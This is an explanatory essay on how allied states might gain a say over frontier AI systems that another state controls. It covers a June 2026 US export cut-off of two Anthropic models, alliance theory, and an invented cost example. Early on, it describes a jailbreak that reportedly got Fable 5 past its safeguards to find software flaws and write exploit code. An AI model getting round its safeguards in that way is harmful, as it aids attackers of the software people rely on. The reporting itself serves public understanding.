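# How allies can gain a say over frontier AI systems controlled by another state

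## Who decides which countries may use a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and computers that run it. A few companies train such systems, and the leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. Most users, including most governments, never hold a copy. They send requests over the internet to a data centre and get answers back, and they can do this only as long as whoever controls the system allows it.

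The developer is the company that trained the model. The host state is the state whose law binds the developer, and it can order the developer to grant, limit or end access. A partner is an allied or friendly state that relies on the system but does not control it. In June 2026 the United States, as host state, ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, and users in allied countries lost access to both within hours. The controls lasted eighteen days. Allied governments have since been asking how they might gain a say in the next such decision.

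### The points where someone can stop access

A company or government can restrict a person's or a country's use of a model through the chips, the weights, the cloud service, the user's account or the export licence.

Frontier models run on large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones. Law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that until 2026, export control law dealt with AI almost entirely through these restrictions. The United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* identifies Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries with crucial roles in the chain, which runs from chip design to the lithography machines that print the circuits. Chip controls also work slowly. They can keep a country from running a large model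 at home, but they do not affect a service the country already uses from abroad.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models guard the weights on servers they own or rent. Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall the copies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

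Users reach a frontier model through a cloud service. Anthropic sells its models on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any of these firms can close its service to a region or to everyone. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations there. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, compares this pledge with the June events. But lawsuits take time, and promising to sue doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running.

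The developer decides who may open an account and what each user may do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models at the centre of the June dispute, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic set different terms of access for each. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that inspect each exchange and block work that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

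The host state decides whether to grant an export licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so this too can require a licence. BIS can also quickly impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

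The developer controls the model weights, the service and user accounts from day to day. But a state that requires a licence can decide whom the developer may lawfully serve, and so can block access through all three without operating any of them itself.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary process for new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a coming model is a "covered frontier model", a status that the director of the National Security Agency assigns after a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may choose those partners together with officials. Under the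 order, these provisions may not be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not mention allied governments.

On the day of the order, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, and in early June the European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had the model before the cut-off through an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing. The French technology site Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, names France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among these countries in *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

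Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times carried its report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees,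 some of whom, Rozenshtein pointed out, might be the researchers needed to fix the fault.

The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Any request could have been an unlicensed export, so the company switched both models off for all customers and left its older ones running.

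Two weeks later, in a second letter dated 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic described the organisations approved that day as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an American firm named in the annex could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government could not.

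Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the United States government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research. Anthropic and Washington had still not settled the return of foreign users to Mythos 5. On 1 July the European Commission, whose cybersecurity agency had secured access to the model only weeks before, was again talking to Anthropic about getting it.

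### The reasons and the law

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to repair the model or pull it. Sacks considered the flaw serious and spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

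Anthropic disputed the facts from the first evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later ran the one exploit demonstration on eight other models, several older and weaker, and all produced the same result. It argued that recalling a product on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry if the government applied the standard evenly. Anthropic accepted, however, that the state should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent process.

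Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a strong interest in finding the flaw trivial, but it named the models it tried, so others can repeat the comparison. Lutnick's first letter did not explain the danger, and when a member pressed Kessler for the analysis behind it, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department. An allied government trying to judge whether the cut-off was justified therefore had more information from the company than from the US government.

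Neither account concerns anything an ally had done. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis concludes that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether it was a sound response to a security problem or a clumsy one. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital or bank that depends on the model loses the service even when the host state is not targeting it.

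The legal basis is public in outline. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

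A second difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user sends a prompt and receives text, while the weights stay where they were. BIS advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein suggested that the government could instead argue that some of the model's answers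 might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That theory could support a ban on particular outputs, but Lutnick's letter covered the entire models.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls without conceding any legal point. In a statement quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion.

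Kessler confirmed in testimony that this "is informed" letter had gone through no interagency review, which may matter more to partners than the doctrine. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review companies' applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from any of them. The State Department, where an allied embassy would normally take its objections, therefore had no required part in the decision.

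### "Trusted partners" at Evian

The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still unavailable. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for a working lunch. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they had to fear that it could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that Europe and the United States already relied on each other's technology and that their financial systems were interconnected, so both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best models safely. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect their critical infrastructure.

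These conversations produced the idea of "trusted partners". The scheme would give chosen countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models, which they would use to strengthen their cyber defences, according to a Reuters report carried by Japan Today as *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick around the opening dinner, but the summit ended without an agreement on it. In their joint statement, the leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

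Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the formula as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, which is more than Reuters reported. The magazine argues more convincingly that such a scheme would rank allies by how far Washington trusts them with the technology, and that a state could belong to the Western camp in every other respect and still be excluded.

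The scheme would also not have changed who decides which countries get access. Lutnick's letter of 26 June worked the same way on a small scale, since it relied on a list of approved users that an official could rewrite. Being on such a list restores a partner's access for the time being but gives it no say in who stays on.

### Washington picks the early users

Developers had long chosen for themselves who got access to a new model first. Anthropic did so through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its next generation of models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, after giving it the partners' names.

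Three weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for private companies' releases. The two accounts can be reconciled. Under the June order, developers "collaborate" with officials in selecting early users, and participation is voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies that avoid this voluntary route now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, and after the Fable episode developers could easily see what he meant.

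Outsiders cannot easily learn how the selection works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early September the framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished, though the big developers had read it, and that a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its release. At about the same time, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in American business. The same phrase was used at Evian, but in Washington it referred mainly to companies with early access, and allied governments had no published criteria for judging whether they could qualify.

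On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits them to internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee. It creates no enforceable federal requirements, as IANS notes in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the announced milestones deals with foreign users, and no public agreement has put the Evian formula into practice. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

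### Access, insight and voice

Allied leaders at Evian spoke mostly of access, which is the ability to use a system through a remote service, a copy run on the partner's own territory, or the weights themselves. A partner may also want insight, which is knowledge of what a system can do and what is planned for it, gained through testing, briefing or consultation. Voice is influence over another party's decision, ranging from a right to be consulted to a veto.

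Britain had only the second of these on the night of 12 June. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had spent part of the preceding weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards alongside American officials and private testers. Few outsiders probably knew the model better. Yet Britain had no say in Lutnick's order, and British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Even Britain's insight depends on American goodwill. In September the White House asked to review new models before Britain tests them.

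In early July, the European Union could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, while it waited for Mythos, but it had no say in how long either arrangement would last. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asking for a say. He wanted trusted partners "included in the process", so that they and Washington would apply similar standards to the technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

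China is also a host state. Chinese law binds Alibaba and DeepSeek as American law binds Anthropic, and a government that relies on a service run from China depends on Beijing's permission in the same way. The dependence is different when developers publish their models' weights, as many in China do. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and can keep running the copies it has whatever Beijing decides, but it has no say in whether Alibaba publishes the next model.

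## Autonomy: what a weaker ally gives up for protection

Autonomy is a state's ability to choose and carry out its own policy without another state's permission. Singapore has autonomy over the copies of Qwen it already has, because it can keep running them without anyone's permission. Autonomy comes in degrees and varies by subject. A government may set its own taxes freely and still need a foreign licence to buy chips for a new data centre.

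Sovereignty is the recognised legal right to govern a territory, and a state can keep it in full while its autonomy shrinks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this danger for Japan, South Korea and the European states. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may stay formally sovereign but lose practical control over systems its hospitals, factories and armed forces depend on. The same distinction applied to France in 1966. Leaving NATO's integrated military command did not change its legal rights, but restored its ability to decide alone what its forces would do in a war.

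Self-sufficiency means producing at home everything a policy requires. A state can have autonomy without it if it holds stocks, owns a copy or can turn to another supplier. Brookings rejects self-sufficiency as a goal in AI and recommends "modular sovereignty", under which several countries would pool the expensive work, such as large training runs, and each would keep control over how it uses the results. Even a national model usually has foreign parts. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, whose sale American law can restrict.

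Autonomy also differs from voice, because an autonomous partner does not need the other party's decision. If Britain had had its own model comparable to Fable 5, it could have carried on in June without asking Washington.

### Why strong and weak states make a deal

Michael Altfeld's *The Decision to Ally* (1984) presents an economic theory of alliances in which a government wants security, autonomy and civilian wealth but must trade them off against each other. It can gain security by buying weapons, which reduces civilian wealth, or by finding allies, which reduces its autonomy because an ally expects support for policies the government would not have chosen by itself. In his theory, an alliance forms only when each side values the security it gains more than the autonomy it loses.

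James Morrow argued in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) that a great power allies with a small country, whose army adds almost nothing to its own, to gain autonomy rather than security. He defined security as a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue the changes it wants, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A base on an ally's territory lets the great power act in a distant region, and influence over the ally's foreign policy removes an obstacle to the changes it wants.

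Morrow's argument depends on diminishing returns. A great power is already fairly safe, so it loses little by giving up some security in exchange for a base or a compliant ally that serves its ambitions abroad. A small state has much to fear and few ambitions it could carry out alone, so it can accept less freedom of action in return for protection, which it values more.

The Japanese-American security treaty of 1960 comes close to putting the exchange of autonomy for protection in writing. According to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Article 5 commits both countries to act if someone attacks territory under Japanese administration, and Article 6 lets American forces use bases in Japan for Japan's security and for peace in the wider Far East.

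Morrow predicted that unequal alliances would last longer than alliances between equals. When two equal powers pool their armies, a change in the size of either army upsets the division of benefits and gives one of them a reason to leave. In an unequal alliance, the weaker side mainly gives the stronger side bases and influence, so a change in the size of the weaker side's army hardly affects the bargain.

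He tested this on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, sorting states into minor powers, major powers and superpowers. The nineteenth century had 26 symmetric and 16 asymmetric alliances, and the twentieth had 62 symmetric and 60 asymmetric. In both centuries the asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average. The long-lived blocs of the Cold War cannot explain the nineteenth-century result.

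In this test, however, Morrow could observe the allies' rank and the length of the alliance, but not the exchange of autonomy for protection. A weak state might stay in an unequal alliance simply because it has no alternative.

Later research supports the theory but does not close this gap. Scott Bennett's *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) compared four explanations of how long alliances last, using data on 207 alliances and a statistical model that estimates the chance of an alliance ending at any given time. Key elements of the security-autonomy account had the expected effects. Habit did not seem to hold alliances together, since they became more likely to dissolve as they aged.

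Turney (2017) examined this trade more directly by looking at what treaties contain. Among two-member alliances from 1815 to 2003, those between unequal powers more often included base rights, military aid, regular contact between the armed forces and a formal organisation. Inequality affected the depth of these arrangements more than twice as much as a promise to fight did. The overall pattern did not hold among the United States' own alliances, though it also kept its deepest arrangements almost entirely for weaker allies.

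A concession can also give the stronger ally something to defend. In *Signaling Commitments by Investing Costs*, Sprecher (1999) studied twenty alliances meant to deter an attack on a weaker member. Great powers were more likely to intervene in a crisis when the attacker threatened the autonomy benefits they drew from the alliance. If the same is true of AI, a partner's best concession is one that the host state would lose by cutting the partner off, which rules out a one-off payment.

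### What Japan got back as it grew stronger

Morrow expected an ally whose military strength was growing to ask for some of its autonomy back. Japan's record is hard to reconcile with that expectation. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and it has taken on much wider duties. In 1978 the US-Japan defence guidelines dealt mainly with an attack on Japan, but by 2015 they also covered attacks on other countries, space and cyberspace. Yet the area of American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Japan has also helped pay for the American forces since 1978, and its payments have mostly increased.

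Miyaoka concludes that Morrow defined the trade too narrowly. Since 1948 the United States has expected its allies to contribute to security as well as give up autonomy, and Japan ended up doing more of both. One possible reason he gives is an American fear that a surrendered base would be hard to get back. He also points out that the bases protect Japan, because an attacker would probably hit American troops and bring the United States into the war. So a Japanese government that didn't press for changes to the bases may have been keeping protection it valued rather than failing to bargain.

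A concession that an ally makes in negotiations over AI can outlast the weakness that led to it. A government that accepts foreign inspection of its data centres this year may still be subject to inspection when it has a good model of its own.

### Consent, control and central positions

In a 1996 article, *Anarchy, Hierarchy, and the Variety of International Relations*, David Lake ranked security relationships by who has the authority to decide. They range from alliance, where each state keeps full authority over its decisions, to empire, where one state decides for both. Moving towards empire protects the stronger state against a partner that acts independently, but the relationship takes more resources to run. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), Lake argued that weaker states often willingly accept another state's authority in exchange for protection and a predictable order.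 The stronger state then has to restrain itself, because it would lose their consent if it abused its position.

Lake's critics can fairly object that consent is hard to recognise, because a state may obey in the same way whether it considers the arrangement legitimate or has no alternative. If partners accept American terms for a frontier model when the only other choice is a much weaker model, their acceptance does not show that they find the terms fair.

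Lake's idea of residual control is easier to apply. Residual control is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Nobody had agreed with allied governments on what should happen if a researcher found a jailbreak in a model they used, and the Commerce Department decided alone. This suggests that it held residual control over allies' access, even though Lake would class their relationship with Washington as an alliance, at the freest end of his scale.

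Victor Cha's *Powerplay* (published as an article in 2009 and a book in 2016) argues that the United States made separate treaties with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan after 1945, instead of building an Asian NATO, partly to control them. Syngman Rhee in Seoul and Chiang Kai-shek in Taipei hoped to reunite their countries by force, and American officials feared that either might start a war that the United States would have to finish. A small ally that faced Washington alone and depended on it for money and weapons was easier to restrain than one backed by other members of a large alliance.

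In *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein offered another explanation for the United States' separate treaties with its Asian allies. They argued that American officials saw Europeans as members of a common community and Asians as outsiders. American control over these allies was also far from complete. In June 1953, South Korean President Syngman Rhee freed about 27,000 prisoners of war to wreck the armistice talks, and he still got a defense treaty with the United States that autumn.

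American AI diplomacy offers some evidence of a similar wish for control. Pax Silica is a Washington-led group of 24 signatories that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell partner governments they cannot combine the group's declaration with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and officials could use the same words against a joint European, Japanese and Korean project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is evidence of what some officials wanted, but not yet of American policy.

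In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can have this sort of power without an alliance. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European rules and heavy American pressure.

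The state that hosts a remotely run AI model may be able to cut off the service and to demand the questions that users have sent. An ally that sends government work to such a model therefore gives up some privacy and some independence, even if the host never interrupts the service.

Using a hub as a weapon also encourages others to build alternatives to it, which many critics consider the main limit on Farrell and Newman's argument. Building alternatives has proved difficult in finance. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going, but it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. AI users can avoid a hub more easily by switching to an open-weight model, though it may be less capable.

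Some countries may gain from standing between the two largest AI powers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can delay choosing sides, cooperate with each power on selected matters, and help set standards that both accept. Because outsiders cannot easily see how a frontier model works, Tran expects whoever runs trusted tests and certification to gain influence. That could let a middle power help write the rules, but the United States could still order an American model shut off in South Korea.

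### Which parts of the theory survive

Frontier AI fits the basic exchange well. Partners want a capability they cannot easily produce, and the host state wants things they can give, including support for its export controls and distance from Chinese projects. The European Union returned to negotiations the day after the June controls ended, which suggests that it was still interested in a deal.

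The theory suits AI better than military protection in one respect. *Multiple goals or deterrence* contrasts Morrow's assumption with an older theory by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, in which an alliance supplies a collective good. If a large ally deters an invader, its small neighbours are safer whether or not they contribute, so they are tempted to contribute too little. An AI developer, by contrast, can refuse service to a single country or customer. The host state therefore doesn't have to tolerate free riders, and it can seek separate concessions from each partner.

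The expectation that unequal bargains will last looks much weaker for AI access than for military protection. An army takes time to leave an ally's territory, and its departure is visible, whereas Anthropic switched off two models on the evening it received Lutnick's letter. A partner that has changed its trade policy or withdrawn from a joint project in exchange for access cannot undo those steps as quickly. The host state also has nothing comparable to its troops in Japan at risk alongside the partner, unless it too depends on the partner's system.

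Morrow also wrote about bargains between states, whereas here a private company supplies the AI. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes how even the American military could not be sure of using a company's model as it wished. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When officials asked in early 2026 for the right to use its model Claude for any lawful military purpose, the company refused. That February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave most of them six months to switch.

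A partner therefore faces two separate risks: the developer may refuse to support a particular use despite the partner's concessions to Washington, and Washington may cut off service despite a good contract with the developer. But the developer loses revenue and reputation when foreign customers are cut off, so its interests in reliable service are often closer to the partner's than to its own government's. Fried sees the larger dispute as one over whether a company should hold "a de facto veto over state action". Allies have reason to worry about a company with that power, but also to want its support.

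A further problem is that the gap between leaders and followers keeps changing. Morrow could treat a minor power's weakness as fairly permanent, but open models improve quickly. Tran cites an estimate that they have trailed closed ones by five to twelve months on standard tests. A partner has less reason to make concessions for access when a good open model appears, and more when a closed model pulls ahead, so an agreement that seemed fair when signed could seem like a bad deal to one side months later. Even a short gap may matter in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that a defender's older one misses.

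The reason for making a deal still holds, but Morrow's grounds for expecting the deal to last mostly do not. They depend on protection being slow to withdraw and on the difference in power changing slowly.

### Four choices in numbers

*Arms versus allies* (Morrow, 1993) compares two ways a state can make itself safer. Building weapons takes money from other uses, and forming an alliance means giving up interests that conflict with the ally's, so either can provoke opposition at home. Morrow applied this to the 1860s, when Austria and France failed to ally against Prussia although both had reason to fear it. A partner choosing between developing its own AI system and relying on a foreign one faces a similar decision.

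The figures here are invented, only to show how the choice works. Suppose access to a foreign frontier system is worth 100 a year to a partner. If the host state cuts off access, the partner gets nothing that year and loses a further 50 through disruption. The risk of a cutoff is 20 per cent a year.

The partner could instead rely on a domestic system worth 65 a year after its running costs. Or it could use the foreign system and keep the domestic one ready as a fallback, for an extra 15 a year. A cut-off would then cause no disruption and leave it with the domestic system's 65. Finally, it could make policy concessions that cost it 10 a year in return for a lower cut-off risk of 5 per cent.

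| Choice | Calculation | Average value per year | Value in a year with a cut-off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Foreign access alone | 80% × 100 − 20% × 50 | 70 | −50 |
| Domestic system alone | 65 whatever the host state does | 65 | 65 |
| Access with a domestic fallback | 80% × 100 + 20% × 65 − 15 | 78 | 50 |
| Access with policy concessions | 95% × 100 − 5% × 50 − 10 | 82.5 | −60 |

On these averages, the partner should make the concessions. Safer access is worth 92.5 before subtracting the value of what the partner concedes, which is 14.5 more than the fallback option. If the partner concedes more than 14.5 in value, the fallback is better.

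That limit changes with technology. If a new open-weight model raises the value of the domestic system from 65 to 80, the fallback option is worth 81 and the partner should concede no more than 11.5. If the foreign system pulls so far ahead that the domestic one is worth only 50, the limit rises to 17.5. A government that signs a long agreement conceding 17.5 may regret it if the limit later falls to 11.5.

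The calculation also assumes that the host state will keep its word. If the concessions amount to a loss of 10, the partner does better than with a fallback only if the true risk of a cut-off is below 8 per cent. The partner can see what it has given up but cannot observe that risk, and a few years without a cut-off would not show whether it was 5 per cent or 10.

Averages may be the wrong guide. A partner that has made concessions and is cut off anyway ends that year at minus 60, while one with a fallback ends it at 50. A government whose hospitals or power grid run on the system could reasonably give up an average of 4.5 a year to avoid ending a year at minus 60.

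## Entrapment and assurance: how access could draw a partner into another state's conflicts

Concessions that make a partner's access safer can expose the partner to entrapment, which happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict or policy that the state's own interests do not justify. Abandonment, the other danger, is an ally's failure to give promised support. For a partner that relies on foreign AI, this includes losing access when it needs the system.

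The partner in the numerical example gained an average of 4.5 a year by making concessions instead of keeping a domestic fallback. If the concessions also brought a 1.5 per cent chance each year of a conflict in which it would lose 300, the expected loss would wipe out that gain.

### Why protection against one risk raises the other

Michael Mandelbaum paired the terms abandonment and entrapment in a 1981 book on nuclear weapons, and Snyder (1984) built a theory on them in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. A state that fears abandonment can promise its ally firmer support, but the ally then has less reason to avoid quarrels, and the state has fewer other allies to turn to. A state that fears entrapment in its ally's quarrels can keep its promise vague or threaten to stay out. This gives it leverage, but the ally may decide that the alliance is worth little and cut back its own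 support.

Snyder's example is Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War. Grey understood that Germany felt encircled by Britain's growing closeness to France and Russia. He did little to ease that fear, because he might have lost both partners by adopting a friendlier policy towards Germany.

Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weak allies can intensely fear both entrapment and abandonment, since they have few means of preventing either. Scholars often attribute the fear of entrapment to the strong ally and the fear of abandonment to the weak one. In August 2017, when President Trump was threatening North Korea, South Korea's president Moon Jae-in declared that nobody could take military action on the Korean peninsula without his country's consent. His armed forces still held their yearly exercise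 with the Americans that month. Their argument would explain both decisions as an attempt to restrain Washington without giving it a reason to leave.

A partner that relies on American AI has a similar choice. It can host American data centres, adopt American systems in its ministries and join export controls against China. Each of these steps gives Washington more reason to keep serving it, but also ties it more closely to American disputes. If it keeps its distance and runs Chinese open-weight models, it is less exposed to those disputes but easier to leave off a list of trusted partners.

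One part of Snyder's theory, that support makes an ally bolder, applies poorly to AI partnerships because the United States hardly needs a small partner's encouragement to confront China or Iran. The danger to the partner comes mostly from buildings, contracts and technical dependence that tie it to decisions Washington would have taken anyway.

### Whose entrapment scholars have counted

Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entanglement from entrapment, which people often confuse. A state is entangled when an alliance pulls it into a costly conflict that it would otherwise have avoided. Entrapment is entanglement for which the ally's own risky or aggressive conduct is to blame. A state that fights because someone attacked its ally without provocation is entangled but not entrapped. Kim expected entrapment to be rare because states write their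 treaties to exclude wars that an ally starts, and strong states have the bargaining power to insist on such terms.

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined all 188 militarised disputes in which the United States took part between 1948 and 2010 for signs that an alliance had drawn it in. He found such signs in 18 disputes, which belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995-96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those five the evidence was mixed, because American leaders had other reasons to act or limited what they did for the ally. He also found at least four cases in which allies held the United States back from escalating.

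Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, objects that Beckley closely examined only the cases that looked like entanglement. Beckley classes the Korean War as free of entanglement, yet American officials argued at the time that failing to fight would damage their credibility with NATO and Japan. Beckley treats such reasoning as the Americans' own mistake, "self-entrapment", because the allies had often not asked them to act. Lind replies that this is one way alliances entangle states. She adds that Beckley's five exceptions are a lot, given that one of them is Vietnam.

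RAND's literature review, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, takes a position between these views. It reports some entanglement but identifies no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally emboldened by the US commitment.

All of this concerns the patron's risk, so it offers little reassurance to a government in Seoul or Abu Dhabi. Beckley attributes American freedom of action to treaty loopholes, promises that Washington sidestepped and a wide choice of allies, which few partners have. He notes that American leaders were often the main advocates of intervention and "cajoled reluctant allies to join the fight". Those allies may have seen entanglement in disputes that he counts as free of it.

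### How often allies keep their promises

A partner accepts the risk of entrapment because it fears abandonment, so it matters how reliable allies are. Early studies found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, looked only at wars that triggered the specific promise in a treaty, and found that allies did what they had promised in 74.5 per cent of cases between 1816 and 1944.

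Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, and the fulfilment rate fell to 50 per cent, with a sharp drop after 1945. For defence pacts alone it was 41 per cent. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for Norway's defence research establishment, re-examined their data, which contain 59 tests of a defence pact before 1945 and 43 afterwards. The published percentages are consistent with allies keeping their promises in 36 of the earlier tests and six of the later ones.

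In these data, the United States never kept a defence promise after 1945. Storm narrowed the American record to five genuine tests. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. American forces gave Taiwan a great deal of help, but a state counts as having fought only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses 100 people in battle.

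Selection also makes allies look less reliable than they are, because an alliance so credible that nobody attacks its members never enters the count. War tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active afterwards. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a newer study, estimates that about two-thirds of alliances were fulfilled over two centuries, and attributes much of the low figure for large alliances since 1945 to a few closely related cases.

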